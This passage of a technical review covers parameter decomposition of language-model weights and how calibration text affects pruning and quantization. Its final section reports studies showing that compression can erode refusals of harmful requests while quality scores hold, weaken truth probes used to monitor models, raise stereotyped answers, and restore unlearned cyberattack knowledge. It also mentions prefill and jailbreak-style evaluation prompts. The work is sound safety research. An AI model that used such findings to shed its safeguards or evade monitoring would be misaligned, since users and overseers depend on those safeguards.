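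With 512 components, the factorization left 40% of the squared size of the matrices unexplained on new sentiment examples and 46% on new examples of another task. Components also tended to split into narrower ones when more were available. The directions hⱼ show where the model is sensitive, but they do not divide the network into parts because they do not add up to its weights.

### Splitting the weights themselves

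Parameter decomposition does divide the network into parts. The first version, APD, used components as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced them with smaller pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. Singular value decomposition has the same form, but here the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. This lets the decomposition represent mechanisms that use features in superposition.

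Many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, so the method looks for a set in which each input needs as few of them as possible. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the subcomponents lie along the two axes, each input needs only one. If they are rotated by 45 degrees, they still add up to the identity matrix, but every input needs both. Minimizing the number each input needs therefore determines the rotation, which covariance leaves undetermined.

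To do this counting, the method trains a second network to predict the causal importance of each subcomponent on each input, a number g between 0 and 1. During training, every subcomponent is multiplied by a random number between g and 1. The training loss penalizes both changes in the model's output and high importance. A subcomponent with g = 0 must therefore be removable, completely or in part, in any combination with the others.

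Removing the unimportant subcomponents by different random amounts is a stricter test than removing them all together. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary if they were only removed together. Removing them by different random amounts changes the logit, so both count as important.

The first tests used toy models with known mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, also searches for the most damaging combination of removals and adds an extra penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need. It found about 10,000 subcomponents in 24 weight matrices, with an average of 205 needed at each position in the text. Making more subcomponents available did not increase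 the number in use.

Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, but rose to 40.2 after 320 steps. Evidently, removing certain combinations of subcomponents classed as unimportant can greatly change the model's output.

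An example in the online version of the paper shows why the stricter test matters. The model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". With only six subcomponents switched on, the probability rose to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose how far to switch the others on. A search that allowed for such an adversary kept 150 subcomponents, so the six that can produce the word on their own are only a small part of the calculation that the model performs.

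The subcomponents also differ between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with other random seeds, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.28. Identical directions would score 1, and untrained subcomponents scored 0.01. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

The pieces can still be useful for editing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed only the mechanisms that a 12-layer model used on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Swapping the output directions within two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while predictions on most other tokens hardly changed. But short memorized phrases are an easy target, and the method can miss a mechanism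 if a redundant one has the same effect.

### From subcomponents to mechanisms

A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism can involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents that the model tends to need at the same time. They round each importance to 0 or 1 and count how often two groups are both needed:

sᵢⱼ = Σ gᵢgⱼ, summed over all token positions.

This is their coactivation matrix. They start with every subcomponent in its own group and merge groups when doing so shortens a description of which subcomponents the model needs on each token. Merging removes the need to name two groups separately, but it lengthens the description whenever the model needs only one of them, because both must then be described. A setting, α, determines how much this added length counts. With 1,024 groups and α = 10, two equally common subcomponents should merge if the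 model needs each of them on more than two thirds of the tokens where it needs the other.

The counts include only subcomponents needed at the same position, so they can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens, as happens in attention. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents could be understood on their own.

### Coactivation against Fisher information

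In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested whether coactivation is a good way to group subcomponents. The test kept each decomposition fixed and changed only the similarity measure used for clustering. Mayner had predicted that Fisher information would do better than coactivation, and had set the rules for judging the result in advance. The report is by a single researcher and was shared through Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work on parameter decomposition took place.

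The main measure was the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings by checking which pairs of items each one puts together. It is 1 if the groupings match exactly and averages 0 if the match is no better than chance. For example, suppose the true groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and a method misplaces item 3, giving {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The two groupings have 4 pairs in common, compared with 2.8 expected by chance, and the formula's maximum is 6.5. Misplacing one item out of six therefore lowers the index from 1 to (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

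Mayner used 20 published toy models with known mechanisms, 15 decomposed with SPD (the 2025 method) and 5 with VPD. The "Fisher cosine" similarity compares subcomponents using only output-side gradients, while full K-FAC also includes the inputs. A separate test used 27 decompositions with planted groupings.

| Similarity | Index, 20 published models | Same-group pairs ranked higher, published models | Index, 27 planted decompositions |
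|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 99.7% | 0.00 |
| Full K-FAC | 0.25 | 94.2% | 0.31 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 42.2% | 0.36 |

The middle column shows how often a pair from the same mechanism had a higher similarity than a pair from different mechanisms, with 50% expected by chance. K-FAC did well on this test, so its similarities contained much of the right information even though clustering failed to recover most of the groups. Its index was also 0.80 on the five VPD models. Fisher cosine therefore did much worse than every method based on Fisher information.

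The toy models may also favour coactivation. Their true groups follow input features, so subcomponents in the same group should tend to be needed on the same inputs. The decomposition has already learned to predict when each subcomponent is needed, so clustering them is easy.

In the planted decompositions, the importances gave no useful information about the groups, and Fisher cosine did better. Mayner treats this as a test of a special setting, not as evidence that Fisher information will work whenever coactivation fails. In another constructed test, two mechanisms had independent triggers but the same effect on the output. Coactivation beat Fisher cosine by 0.48, as one would expect, because comparing output effects alone cannot separate the two mechanisms.

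Mayner also clustered the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter language model into 1,024 groups. Nobody knows the true groups in this model, so Mayner tested how well a limited selection of clusters preserved its predictions. Coactivation again did best, with less KL divergence from the intact model than K-FAC, Fisher cosine or any other alternative that gave a valid result. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected coactivation clusters restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her", while the K-FAC clusters restored 0.1%.

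The language model result also has limits. The plan was to use separate documents for choosing the number of clusters and for the final comparison, but the dataset had no document labels, so Mayner separated sequences instead. One set of behaviour tests had only 16 prompts. Coactivation was not better on every measure, since removing its clusters disturbed unrelated text more than removing the K-FAC clusters did. The test also switches subcomponents on and off, much as the decomposition does during training, so it may favour importances learned that way.

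### Which quantities to average

Coactivation is also a second-moment summary. Like activation covariance, sᵢⱼ sums products of two numbers over tokens and discards the individual tokens. For 10,000 subcomponents, the table has about 50 million distinct entries, however much text goes into it. Activation covariance multiplies a layer's raw inputs, and Fisher information multiplies gradients at the current weights. Coactivation multiplies estimates of which subcomponents the model needs on each input. These estimates come from a network trained on the effects of removing subcomponents.

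One interpretation of Mayner's result is that the choice of variables can matter as much as the order of the statistic. A simple average of products may be enough to find mechanisms if the harder analysis has already been done on individual inputs. The planted decompositions fit this interpretation, since averaging could not make up for importances that had no useful signal.

Pairwise averages lose information even when the variables are good. Suppose the model needs each of three subcomponents on half of all tokens, and each pair together on a quarter. The coactivation matrix is then the same in at least two different cases. If the three are independent, the model needs all of them on one token in eight. If it needs the third exactly when it needs only one of the first two, it never needs all three together.

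Mayner's experiment does not establish this interpretation, because the similarity measures it compares differ in several ways at once. For example, Fisher cosine leaves out the inputs, and coactivation benefits from a network trained to estimate importance. A better test would use models whose known mechanisms do not each correspond to one input feature. It would keep the decomposition fixed and cluster its components in four ways, combining either importances or gradients with either pairwise averages or the full record for every token. If the interpretation is right, switching from gradients to importances should improve the groups at least as much as switching from averages to the full record. Repeating the test with directly measured effects of removing each component would show how much the results depend on the learned estimates.

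## Calibration data and lost capabilities

The usual calibration set for a language model is 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from a general source such as C4 or Wikipedia. Such a sample misses rare events, and its mix of topics can favour some common skills over others.

### From calibration text to deleted weights

Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, so both weights equal 1. The first input has a mean square of 9 on computer code and 0.01 on web text, while the second has a mean square of 1 on both. If the calibration sample is all web text, Wanda gives the weights scores of 0.1 and 1 and deletes the first weight. If a quarter of the sample is code, the scores become 1.5 and 1, and Wanda deletes the second.

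SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the weights it keeps. An adjustment that is perfect for the calibration text can cause a larger error on other text than no adjustment would. Suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, each with a weight of 1 and a mean square of 1, and the inputs are always equal on web text and always opposite on code. Calibrated on web text, SparseGPT deletes the first weight and raises the second to 2, which leaves the output on web text unchanged. On code, where the two inputs used to cancel, the output now has a mean square of 4. Wanda would leave the second weight at 1, for a mean squared error of 1 on both kinds of text.

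Adding more calibration text from the same source has little effect on which weights are pruned. When Monaco and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with 128 random passages and once with 1,024, the two sets of deleted weights overlapped by 98–99%. When they instead chose 128 passages for their varied vocabulary, the overlap with the weights deleted using random passages fell to about 90%.

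### What an average score can hide

In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), Xu, Xing and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, with four different calibration texts. The model calibrated on C4 kept only 0.4% of its original score on programming tests, while one calibrated on a mixture that included code kept 52.3%. The text hardly seemed to matter on two multiple-choice tests of common sense, where average accuracy was between 66.0% and 68.8%. Williams and Aletras had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 from averages over tests of this kind, at sparsities of up to 50%.

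The average did not reflect this because it included no programming test. A broader average can still hide losses if higher scores on other tests offset them. With Wanda at 60% sparsity, four calibration texts gave almost the same average over general, commonsense, programming and mathematics tests, from 34.0% to 34.9% of the original scores, but the separate scores for general tests, programming and mathematics varied by 6 to 7 points.

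Even on a single test, two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) compared the majority prediction of 30 pruned copies with that of 30 unpruned copies for two older kinds of text classifier, BERT and BiLSTM. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing half of BERT's weights changed the majority prediction on 5% to 26% of examples, depending on the pruning method. If half of those changes corrected errors and half introduced them, accuracy would stay the same.

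Accuracy fell much further on these examples than on the whole test, partly because they were defined to include every example whose majority prediction changed. They also tended to be longer and to contain harder words, and they came from both common and rare classes. The study did not vary the calibration text, and its models are far smaller than current language models, so the percentages may not apply to those models.

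### Changing only the text

Xu and colleagues compared 15 single sources of calibration data and several mixtures, each with 128 sequences and eight random seeds. The table shows what share of its original scores LLaMA-3.1-8B kept at 60% sparsity. MetaMath is a set of mathematics problems with solutions. The balanced mixture takes a quarter of its sequences from each of the four kinds of text. Every column except the last is for SparseGPT.

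| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Average | Average with Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| Wikipedia | 56.4% | 82.0% | 7.1% | 18.6% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| MetaMath | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 34.9% |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% | 55.9% | 37.1% |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.8% | 37.8% |

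No single calibration source preserved every capability. With SparseGPT, the balanced mixture had a higher average than any of the 15 single sources and scored only one point below C4 on general tests. Some of the mixture's text came from the training questions of the test datasets, which could have inflated its scores. But it also kept 64.4% on a separate set of tests that shared no task with the calibration text, compared with 44.4% for C4.

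von Rad and colleagues replaced the default text with equal numbers of training questions from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They tested the change on SparseGPT at 50% sparsity and on AWQ at 4 bits. Each cell shows accuracy with the default text and then with the reasoning text. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a description of everyday events.

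| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.9 → 55.0 | 8.4 → 12.0 | 48.3 → 56.9 | 71.7 → 70.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 74.9 → 80.1 | 43.2 → 59.0 | 66.7 → 66.1 | 75.4 → 71.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, AWQ | 73.3 → 77.9 | 22.0 → 21.6 | 61.2 → 61.2 | 79.2 → 72.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AWQ | 86.6 → 84.5 | 72.2 → 73.8 | 70.8 → 68.0 | 79.6 → 54.7 |

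The pruned models improved on mathematics and mostly kept their knowledge scores. The quantized models gained little overall, and Qwen's HellaSwag score fell from 79.55% to 54.57% (54.67% in the paper's table). Von Rad and colleagues' conclusion that quantization is much less sensitive to calibration text holds only for the gains. With the default text, AWQ had lowered Qwen's HellaSwag score by less than one point, which left little for better text to recover, though worse text could still do damage. Using calibration text on the same subject as a test did not guarantee protection either, as Qwen's ARC-Challenge score fell from 54.4% to 42.5% even though a third of the new text came from that test's own training questions.

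Other results for quantization are more favourable. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) calibrated two models on Wikipedia text or on questions about common sense, mathematics or code. They used SparseGPT and Wanda at 50% sparsity, and GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits. In all 24 combinations of model, method and skill, the model scored best on the skill when calibrated on questions about it. With AWQ, for example, calibrating on mathematics questions raised LLaMA3-8B's mathematics score from 36.5% to 41.9%.

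Any single difference of this size may be partly due to chance. With GPTQ on Qwen2.5-7B, using 128 calibration sequences instead of 16 lowered the programming score from 57.7% to 34.0%, which is hard to explain except as instability. The consistency across 24 comparisons is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

He and colleagues also found that the form of the calibration text matters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.8% on mathematics when they calibrated AWQ on commonsense questions with the reasoning written out, and 47.3% when they used ordinary pretraining text. The questions were not about mathematics, so the written reasoning probably helped.

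### Text written by the model itself

Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer produce text quite unlike web pages. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, tested whether such a model's own writing makes better calibration text. They had each model solve each mathematics problem 16 times and discarded the problems it nearly always got right. They generally chose the median-length solution from the correct ones for each remaining problem. Every calibration set contained 128 sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.

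The table gives average accuracy on five tests of mathematics and science at 50% sparsity. Both models are smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and learned to reason from its outputs.

| Calibration text | Qwen-7B, SparseGPT | Qwen-7B, Wanda | Llama-8B, SparseGPT | Llama-8B, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 65.2% | 65.2% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| C4 | 50.9% | 45.4% | 36.0% | 29.8% |
| Mathematics with published solutions | 55.9% | 54.9% | 43.8% | 35.8% |
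| The model's own solutions, unselected | 60.1% | 56.6% | 48.2% | 37.7% |
| The model's own solutions, selected | 62.0% | 58.0% | 49.6% | 38.2% |

The improvement depended on the reasoning in the solutions, not only on their mathematical content. When Xiang and colleagues removed the reasoning from Qwen-7B's solutions and kept only the final write-up, the SparseGPT average fell from 60.1% to 55.7%, about the same as with published solutions. Incorrect solutions worked almost as well as correct ones, with averages of 40.6% and 41.3% on the three hardest tests. Solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, worked less well and lowered the score on graduate-level science questions by 10 points. These results suggest that calibration text should produce the activations the model will have in use, whether or not the answers in the text are right.

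A model can also generate its own calibration mixture. Xu and colleagues had models generate text for each of the four skills, kept passages whose perplexity was in a range typical of that skill, and avoided repeated phrases. After pruning to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 57.1% of its scores with the generated text and 58.8% with the balanced mixture of real text. Qwen2.5-7B kept 75.8% with generated text and 74.0% with real text. With random passages from the same four pools, LLaMA kept only 49.2%, so selecting passages mattered as well as covering all the skills.

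### Languages other than English

The default calibration text is English, so compression might damage other languages more. Von Rad and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in English and more than a dozen other languages. They found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

That conclusion depends on how one measures the loss. Guessing should score about 25% on this test, and the original LLaMA-3.1-8B scored only 47.5% in the five languages with the least text. After Wanda removed half the weights, the model kept 75% of its margin over guessing in English but only 30% in those five languages. With GPTQ at 4 bits, it kept 84% and 83%. Pruning with English text therefore appears to have hurt this model's performance more in those five languages than in English, while quantization did not. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda preserved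 91% of the raw score in languages with plenty of text and 89% in the others.

Studies disagree about whether calibrating on text in the target language helps. He et al. found that it did on a multilingual test, but LLaMA3-8B quantized with GPTQ scored 16.7% on mathematics after calibration on Japanese text, compared with 31.2% after calibration on English text. Monaco et al. found no need to match languages, and some Spanish scores were higher with Chinese calibration text than with Spanish.

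Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how much damage compression did. When Monaco and colleagues used Wanda at 25% sparsity, Llama scored between 58.9% and 60.0% on a Spanish knowledge test with every calibration text they tried, compared with 59.0% for the uncompressed model. Because compression did almost no harm to the score, this test could not show which text best protects the model's Spanish knowledge.

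### Choosing text for its vocabulary

ZipCal, a method from Monaco and colleagues, chooses calibration text without running the model. It repeatedly adds the passage with the most words not yet in the sample. Selection took about 11 seconds per dataset on average, compared with about 40 minutes for COLA, a method from He and colleagues that chooses passages using the activations they produce in the model.

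The table shows how many points ZipCal gained or lost in average accuracy on 11 tests. 2SSP is a pruning method that removes whole units and attention modules.

| Compression | Llama-3.1-8B, compared with random text | Llama-3.1-8B, compared with COLA | Gemma-2-9B, compared with COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 25% sparsity | +0.69 | +0.47 | +0.42 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | +0.88 | −0.13 | +0.85 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +0.58 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
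| 2SSP, 25% sparsity | not compared | −1.42 | −0.73 |

ZipCal is a good choice if speed matters, but its effect on accuracy is small. With GPTQ, about three quarters of its gain over random text came from a single test, and the Gemma results varied by about 0.8 points between random seeds. Passage length may also explain some of the gains, because ZipCal tends to choose longer passages. When Monaco and colleagues cut every passage to 64 tokens, ZipCal scored 2.9 points lower than COLA with Wanda but 2.6 points higher with AWQ.

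A version that draws on several kinds of text beat COLA by an average of 2.01 points across eleven tests with Wanda on Llama. Most of that gain came from one knowledge test, where its score of 76.4% looks like an error because the uncompressed model scored only 62.3%. The average gain on the other ten tests was 0.8 points.

Choosing unusual words makes the sample less representative of common words. Monaco and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence between word frequencies in the sample and in the full dataset. On HellaSwag, ZipCal lowered the divergence for the rarer 90% of words from 16.40 to 7.87, but raised it for the most common 10% from 1.02 to 2.73.

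The number of rare words in a sample did not reliably predict how well the compressed model performed. The sample's entropy, which is higher when the words are more evenly distributed, had a correlation of 0.94 with performance. A correlation this high could reach the reported significance level with as few as seven calibration sets, so the exact figure may be imprecise. But the result fits how these methods average squares over 262,144 tokens, since one more rare word hardly changes that average, while a different overall mix of words can change it a lot.

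Xu and colleagues similarly found, across their 15 sources, that text with more repeated four-word phrases preserved general abilities less well under Wanda, with a correlation of −0.79. This was the only one of 48 correlations that remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### Missing text or too much compression?

Poor calibration text and excessive compression can both cause a low score. Changing only the text, while keeping the model, method and compression level fixed, separates the two effects. Any improvement in the score measures the damage that better text can prevent. The table shows this comparison for LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, with scores averaged over the four kinds of test from Xu and colleagues.

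| Weights removed | Lost with C4 | Recovered with the balanced mixture | Still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.7 points | 4.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 40% | 18.3 points | 9.6 points | 8.7 points |
| 50% | 37.9 points | 17.2 points | 20.8 points |
| 60% | 60.0 points | 18.8 points | 41.2 points |

Better calibration text recovered about two thirds of the loss at 30% sparsity but less than a third at 60%. The number of points recovered hardly grew after 50%, while the remaining loss doubled. The last column is an upper limit on the loss caused by removing too many weights, because even better text or a better pruning method might recover more.

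The benefit of changing the calibration text varies by model. When Xiang and colleagues pruned models to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, the best text recovered 78% of the loss caused by calibrating on C4 in Qwen-7B, leaving a loss of 3.2 points. In Llama-8B it recovered 47%, leaving 15.2 points.

The compression method matters too, but Wanda can also be sensitive to calibration text. At 60% sparsity on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues found that the choice of text changed the average score by 4.4 points with Wanda and 18.8 with SparseGPT. They suggest that the difference arises because SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights. However, pruning with Wanda at this sparsity did so much damage that even the best text preserved only 38% of the original scores. At 50% sparsity on the Qwen-7B reasoning model, better text improved Wanda's average score by 12.6 points, slightly more than SparseGPT's 11.1.

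The choice of calibration text therefore matters most when pruning to around 40% to 60% sparsity, especially if the model has to write code or long solutions. At 25% sparsity, pruning often does too little damage for the choice to make much difference. For 4-bit quantization, the default text is usually adequate, and the main risk is replacing it with something too narrow. If a broad mixture still leaves a large loss, removing fewer weights or starting from a larger model is likely to help more than changing the text further. At 60% sparsity with the balanced mixture, LLaMA-3.1-70B kept 75% of its original scores, compared with 59% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

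## Safety behaviour after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but such requests are rare in ordinary text. A calibration set of 128 web passages probably contains few or no refusals. The weights that support refusals, like those that support other rarely used mechanisms, may therefore get low importance scores. Compression could then delete or distort them with little change in the results of the usual quality tests. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that the weights that matter most on safety prompts partly differ from those that matter most for ordinary tasks.

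Calibration text that lacks refusals is only one possible reason that compression weakens them. Refusals may be so delicate that any change to the weights as large as the one compression makes would disturb them. Safety training may also change each weight so little that rounding erases the change. Better calibration text helps only if the text is the cause. A method that rounds weights without calibration text can still disturb refusals or erase small changes.

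### Refusals in 51 versions of six models

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether quantized models that still write well also still refuse harmful requests. It covered six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven of these were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, which both use calibration text. Most of the rest were in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on laptops, at about 2 to 8 bits.

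Kadadekar measured quality with three scores. BERTScore compares a model's answers with reference answers by meaning, ROUGE-L compares them by shared word sequences, and the third score estimates coherence. The main safety measure was the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Kadadekar flagged a version if refusals fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality fell by no more than 2 points or rose. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were flagged.

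| Model | AWQ, change in BERTScore | AWQ, change in refusals | GPTQ, change in BERTScore | GPTQ, change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.3 | −61.8 | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.8 | −22.7 | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.5 | −15.9 | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | not tested | not tested | +3.2 | −55.5 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality collapsed along with refusals, so an ordinary quality check would catch the problem. The versions in the table are more worrying because they would pass that check.

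The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. Rounding should not make a model much better, so the 8-point gains for Llama-3.2-1B suggest that BERTScore was measuring something other than quality, such as the style of the answers. Kadadekar counted refusals both by matching phrases and by asking a language model. For one version, the two rates differed by 65 points. But when a second language model relabelled 11,470 answers, every flagged version stayed flagged.

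GGUF versions did much better. By the language model's labels, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points in Q4_K_M, the GGUF format closest in size to AWQ and GPTQ, and in the larger GGUF formats. The largest change was 8.2 points at about 3 bits and 16.4 at about 2 bits, compared with 56.8 for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ. GGUF rounding can work without calibration text, but that alone does not show that the text caused the losses under AWQ and GPTQ.

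The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the formats also differ in how many bits they use, where they place the rounding levels, which layers they store more precisely and which software runs them. Kadadekar also does not name the text used to calibrate AWQ and GPTQ. Isolating the effect of calibration would require a test that changed only the calibration text.

Kadadekar also looked inside 17 of the versions for signs of the damage. Neither changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token nor changes in its overall confidence distinguished the flagged versions from the others. The refusal direction, a direction in activation space that earlier work linked to refusing, had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every quantized version, including those that had largely stopped refusing. Finally, Kadadekar identified the neurons whose activations differed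 most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the rest, which fits the idea that calibration neglects them. But the ratio was no higher in the flagged versions, and neurons selected this way may have larger weights to begin with.

### Rounding errors and random errors of the same size

If refusals are simply fragile, random noise in the weights should damage them as much as rounding does. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The main 4-bit format rounds each weight to the nearest level and uses no calibration text, so a lack of refusals in calibration text cannot explain its results.

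Kaya tested three models before and after quantization in two ways. In the first test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a reply that complied with a harmful request and let the model continue. In the second, the model generated the whole reply to each of 400 prompts designed to get around refusals. After quantization, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often in the first test (24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%), while Llama-3.2-3B complied less often in the second (34.8% of prompts, down from 45.0%). Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

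Kaya then replaced the rounding error in every weight matrix with other errors of the same size. Some versions had the same errors in a shuffled order, some had Gaussian noise, and one had the sign of every error reversed. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies for the two models that had shifted.

| Version | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, free reply |
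|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit rounding | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors, average of six | | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding errors reversed | | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The random errors had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect, although neither reversed result is significant on its own. When Kaya scaled the error from fully reversed to twice its real size, behaviour changed almost in proportion.

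One would expect this if the effect is roughly linear. If E is the list of weight errors and r is the list of how fast the compliance rate changes with each weight, then the change in compliance is about rᵀE, which changes sign with E and averages to zero over random errors. The Fisher estimate of the change in predictions, ½EᵀFE, is the same for E and −E, so it cannot show whether a compressed model will refuse more or less often.

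For these two models, the effect of quantization depended on the particular pattern of errors, not just their size. But a single random pattern can also have a large effect. Six versions of Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same size shifted by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The quantized model's shift of −10.3 is a little less than two standard deviations from their average. Six versions are too few to show that rounding errors are worse for refusals than random errors in general, and the real error may be one unusual draw.

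AWQ stores weights in the same format as the plain 4-bit version. With AWQ, most of the shift remained in Qwen2.5-3B but disappeared in Llama-3.2-3B, so calibration had no consistent effect. Kadadekar, by contrast, found that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 22.7 points. The two studies used different prompts, software and labelling, and two AWQ versions of the same model can have different rounding errors. Both studies found little change with Q4_K_M.

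The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful prompts less often, but this did not make it safer. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), although this comparison was exploratory.

### Refusals, truthfulness and bias after pruning

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole transformer blocks from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The original models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%. A lack of safety examples in the calibration data is unlikely to explain the drop, because a sixth of the examples used to choose which blocks to remove came from safety data. Scores on mathematics and calling software functions also fell almost to zero, so the lost refusals were probably part of much wider damage.

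Pruning can make it harder to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to do this. After Wanda, calibrated on web text, removed half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 90.1% to 77.8%. The accuracy of the best of the four kinds they tried fell from 93.2% to 85.6%. This is a problem for anyone who uses such classifiers to monitor a model, but it does not show that the pruned model makes more false statements.

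Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested social bias with questions that mention two groups of people but don't give enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is always that one cannot tell. They also pruned with Wanda, calibrated on web text. Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights raised perplexity only from 4.37 to 4.52, but it raised the share of stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%. Random guessing among the three options would give 33.3%, so the pruned model was choosing stereotypes and not just failing to understand the questions.

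At this level of pruning, only one of Rath and Maliakkal's three models fits their conclusion that pruning with activations is especially dangerous because it preserves fluency while increasing bias. Wanda, which uses activations, left the stereotype rate almost unchanged in Gemma-2-9B (6.5%) and Phi-3.5-mini (14.4%, from 14.9%). Pruning by magnitude raised Phi's rate to about a third, so Wanda was much safer for that model.

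They also report that at 70% sparsity, 48% to 59% of previously unbiased questions developed some bias under Wanda. A question counts as biased if the model gives a stereotyped answer in any of five attempts. A model that guesses at random would meet that criterion on 87% of questions, so much of the apparent bias at this sparsity may be guessing. The Mistral result at 50% sparsity is better evidence of bias.

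### Unlearned knowledge that returns

The clearest argument that quantization rounds away small weight changes comes from work on unlearning, extra training meant to make a model forget something, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that unlearning usually spreads its effect over billions of weights and moves each one too little for the change to survive quantization. If the rounding levels are whole numbers, a weight that unlearning moves from 3.10 to 3.12 still rounds to 3.

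By one estimate, unlearning that preserves Llama-3.1-8B's other abilities can move a typical weight by at most about 0.000002. The smallest gap between levels in NF4, a common 4-bit format, is about 0.0008, or 380 times as large.

In one result, Sadhu and colleagues found that quantization brought back knowledge a model had unlearned. Qwen3-8B answered 53.7% of a set of questions about cyberattacks correctly before unlearning and 33.3% after it, while its general knowledge score fell by less than 3 points. Quantization to 4 bits raised its accuracy on the cyberattack questions to 44.3%, recovering more than half of the loss. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues that found up to 83% recovery.

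In most of their other tests, however, accuracy changed by 5 points or less, and in some it fell further. Rounding does not erase every small change. If unlearning moves a weight from 3.49 to 3.51, its rounded value goes from 3 to 4, a change 50 times as large. If the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a change of 1/380 of a step pushes about one in 380 across a boundary, and each of these moves by a full step. This preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise. How much knowledge returns would depend on how well the forgetting withstands that noise.

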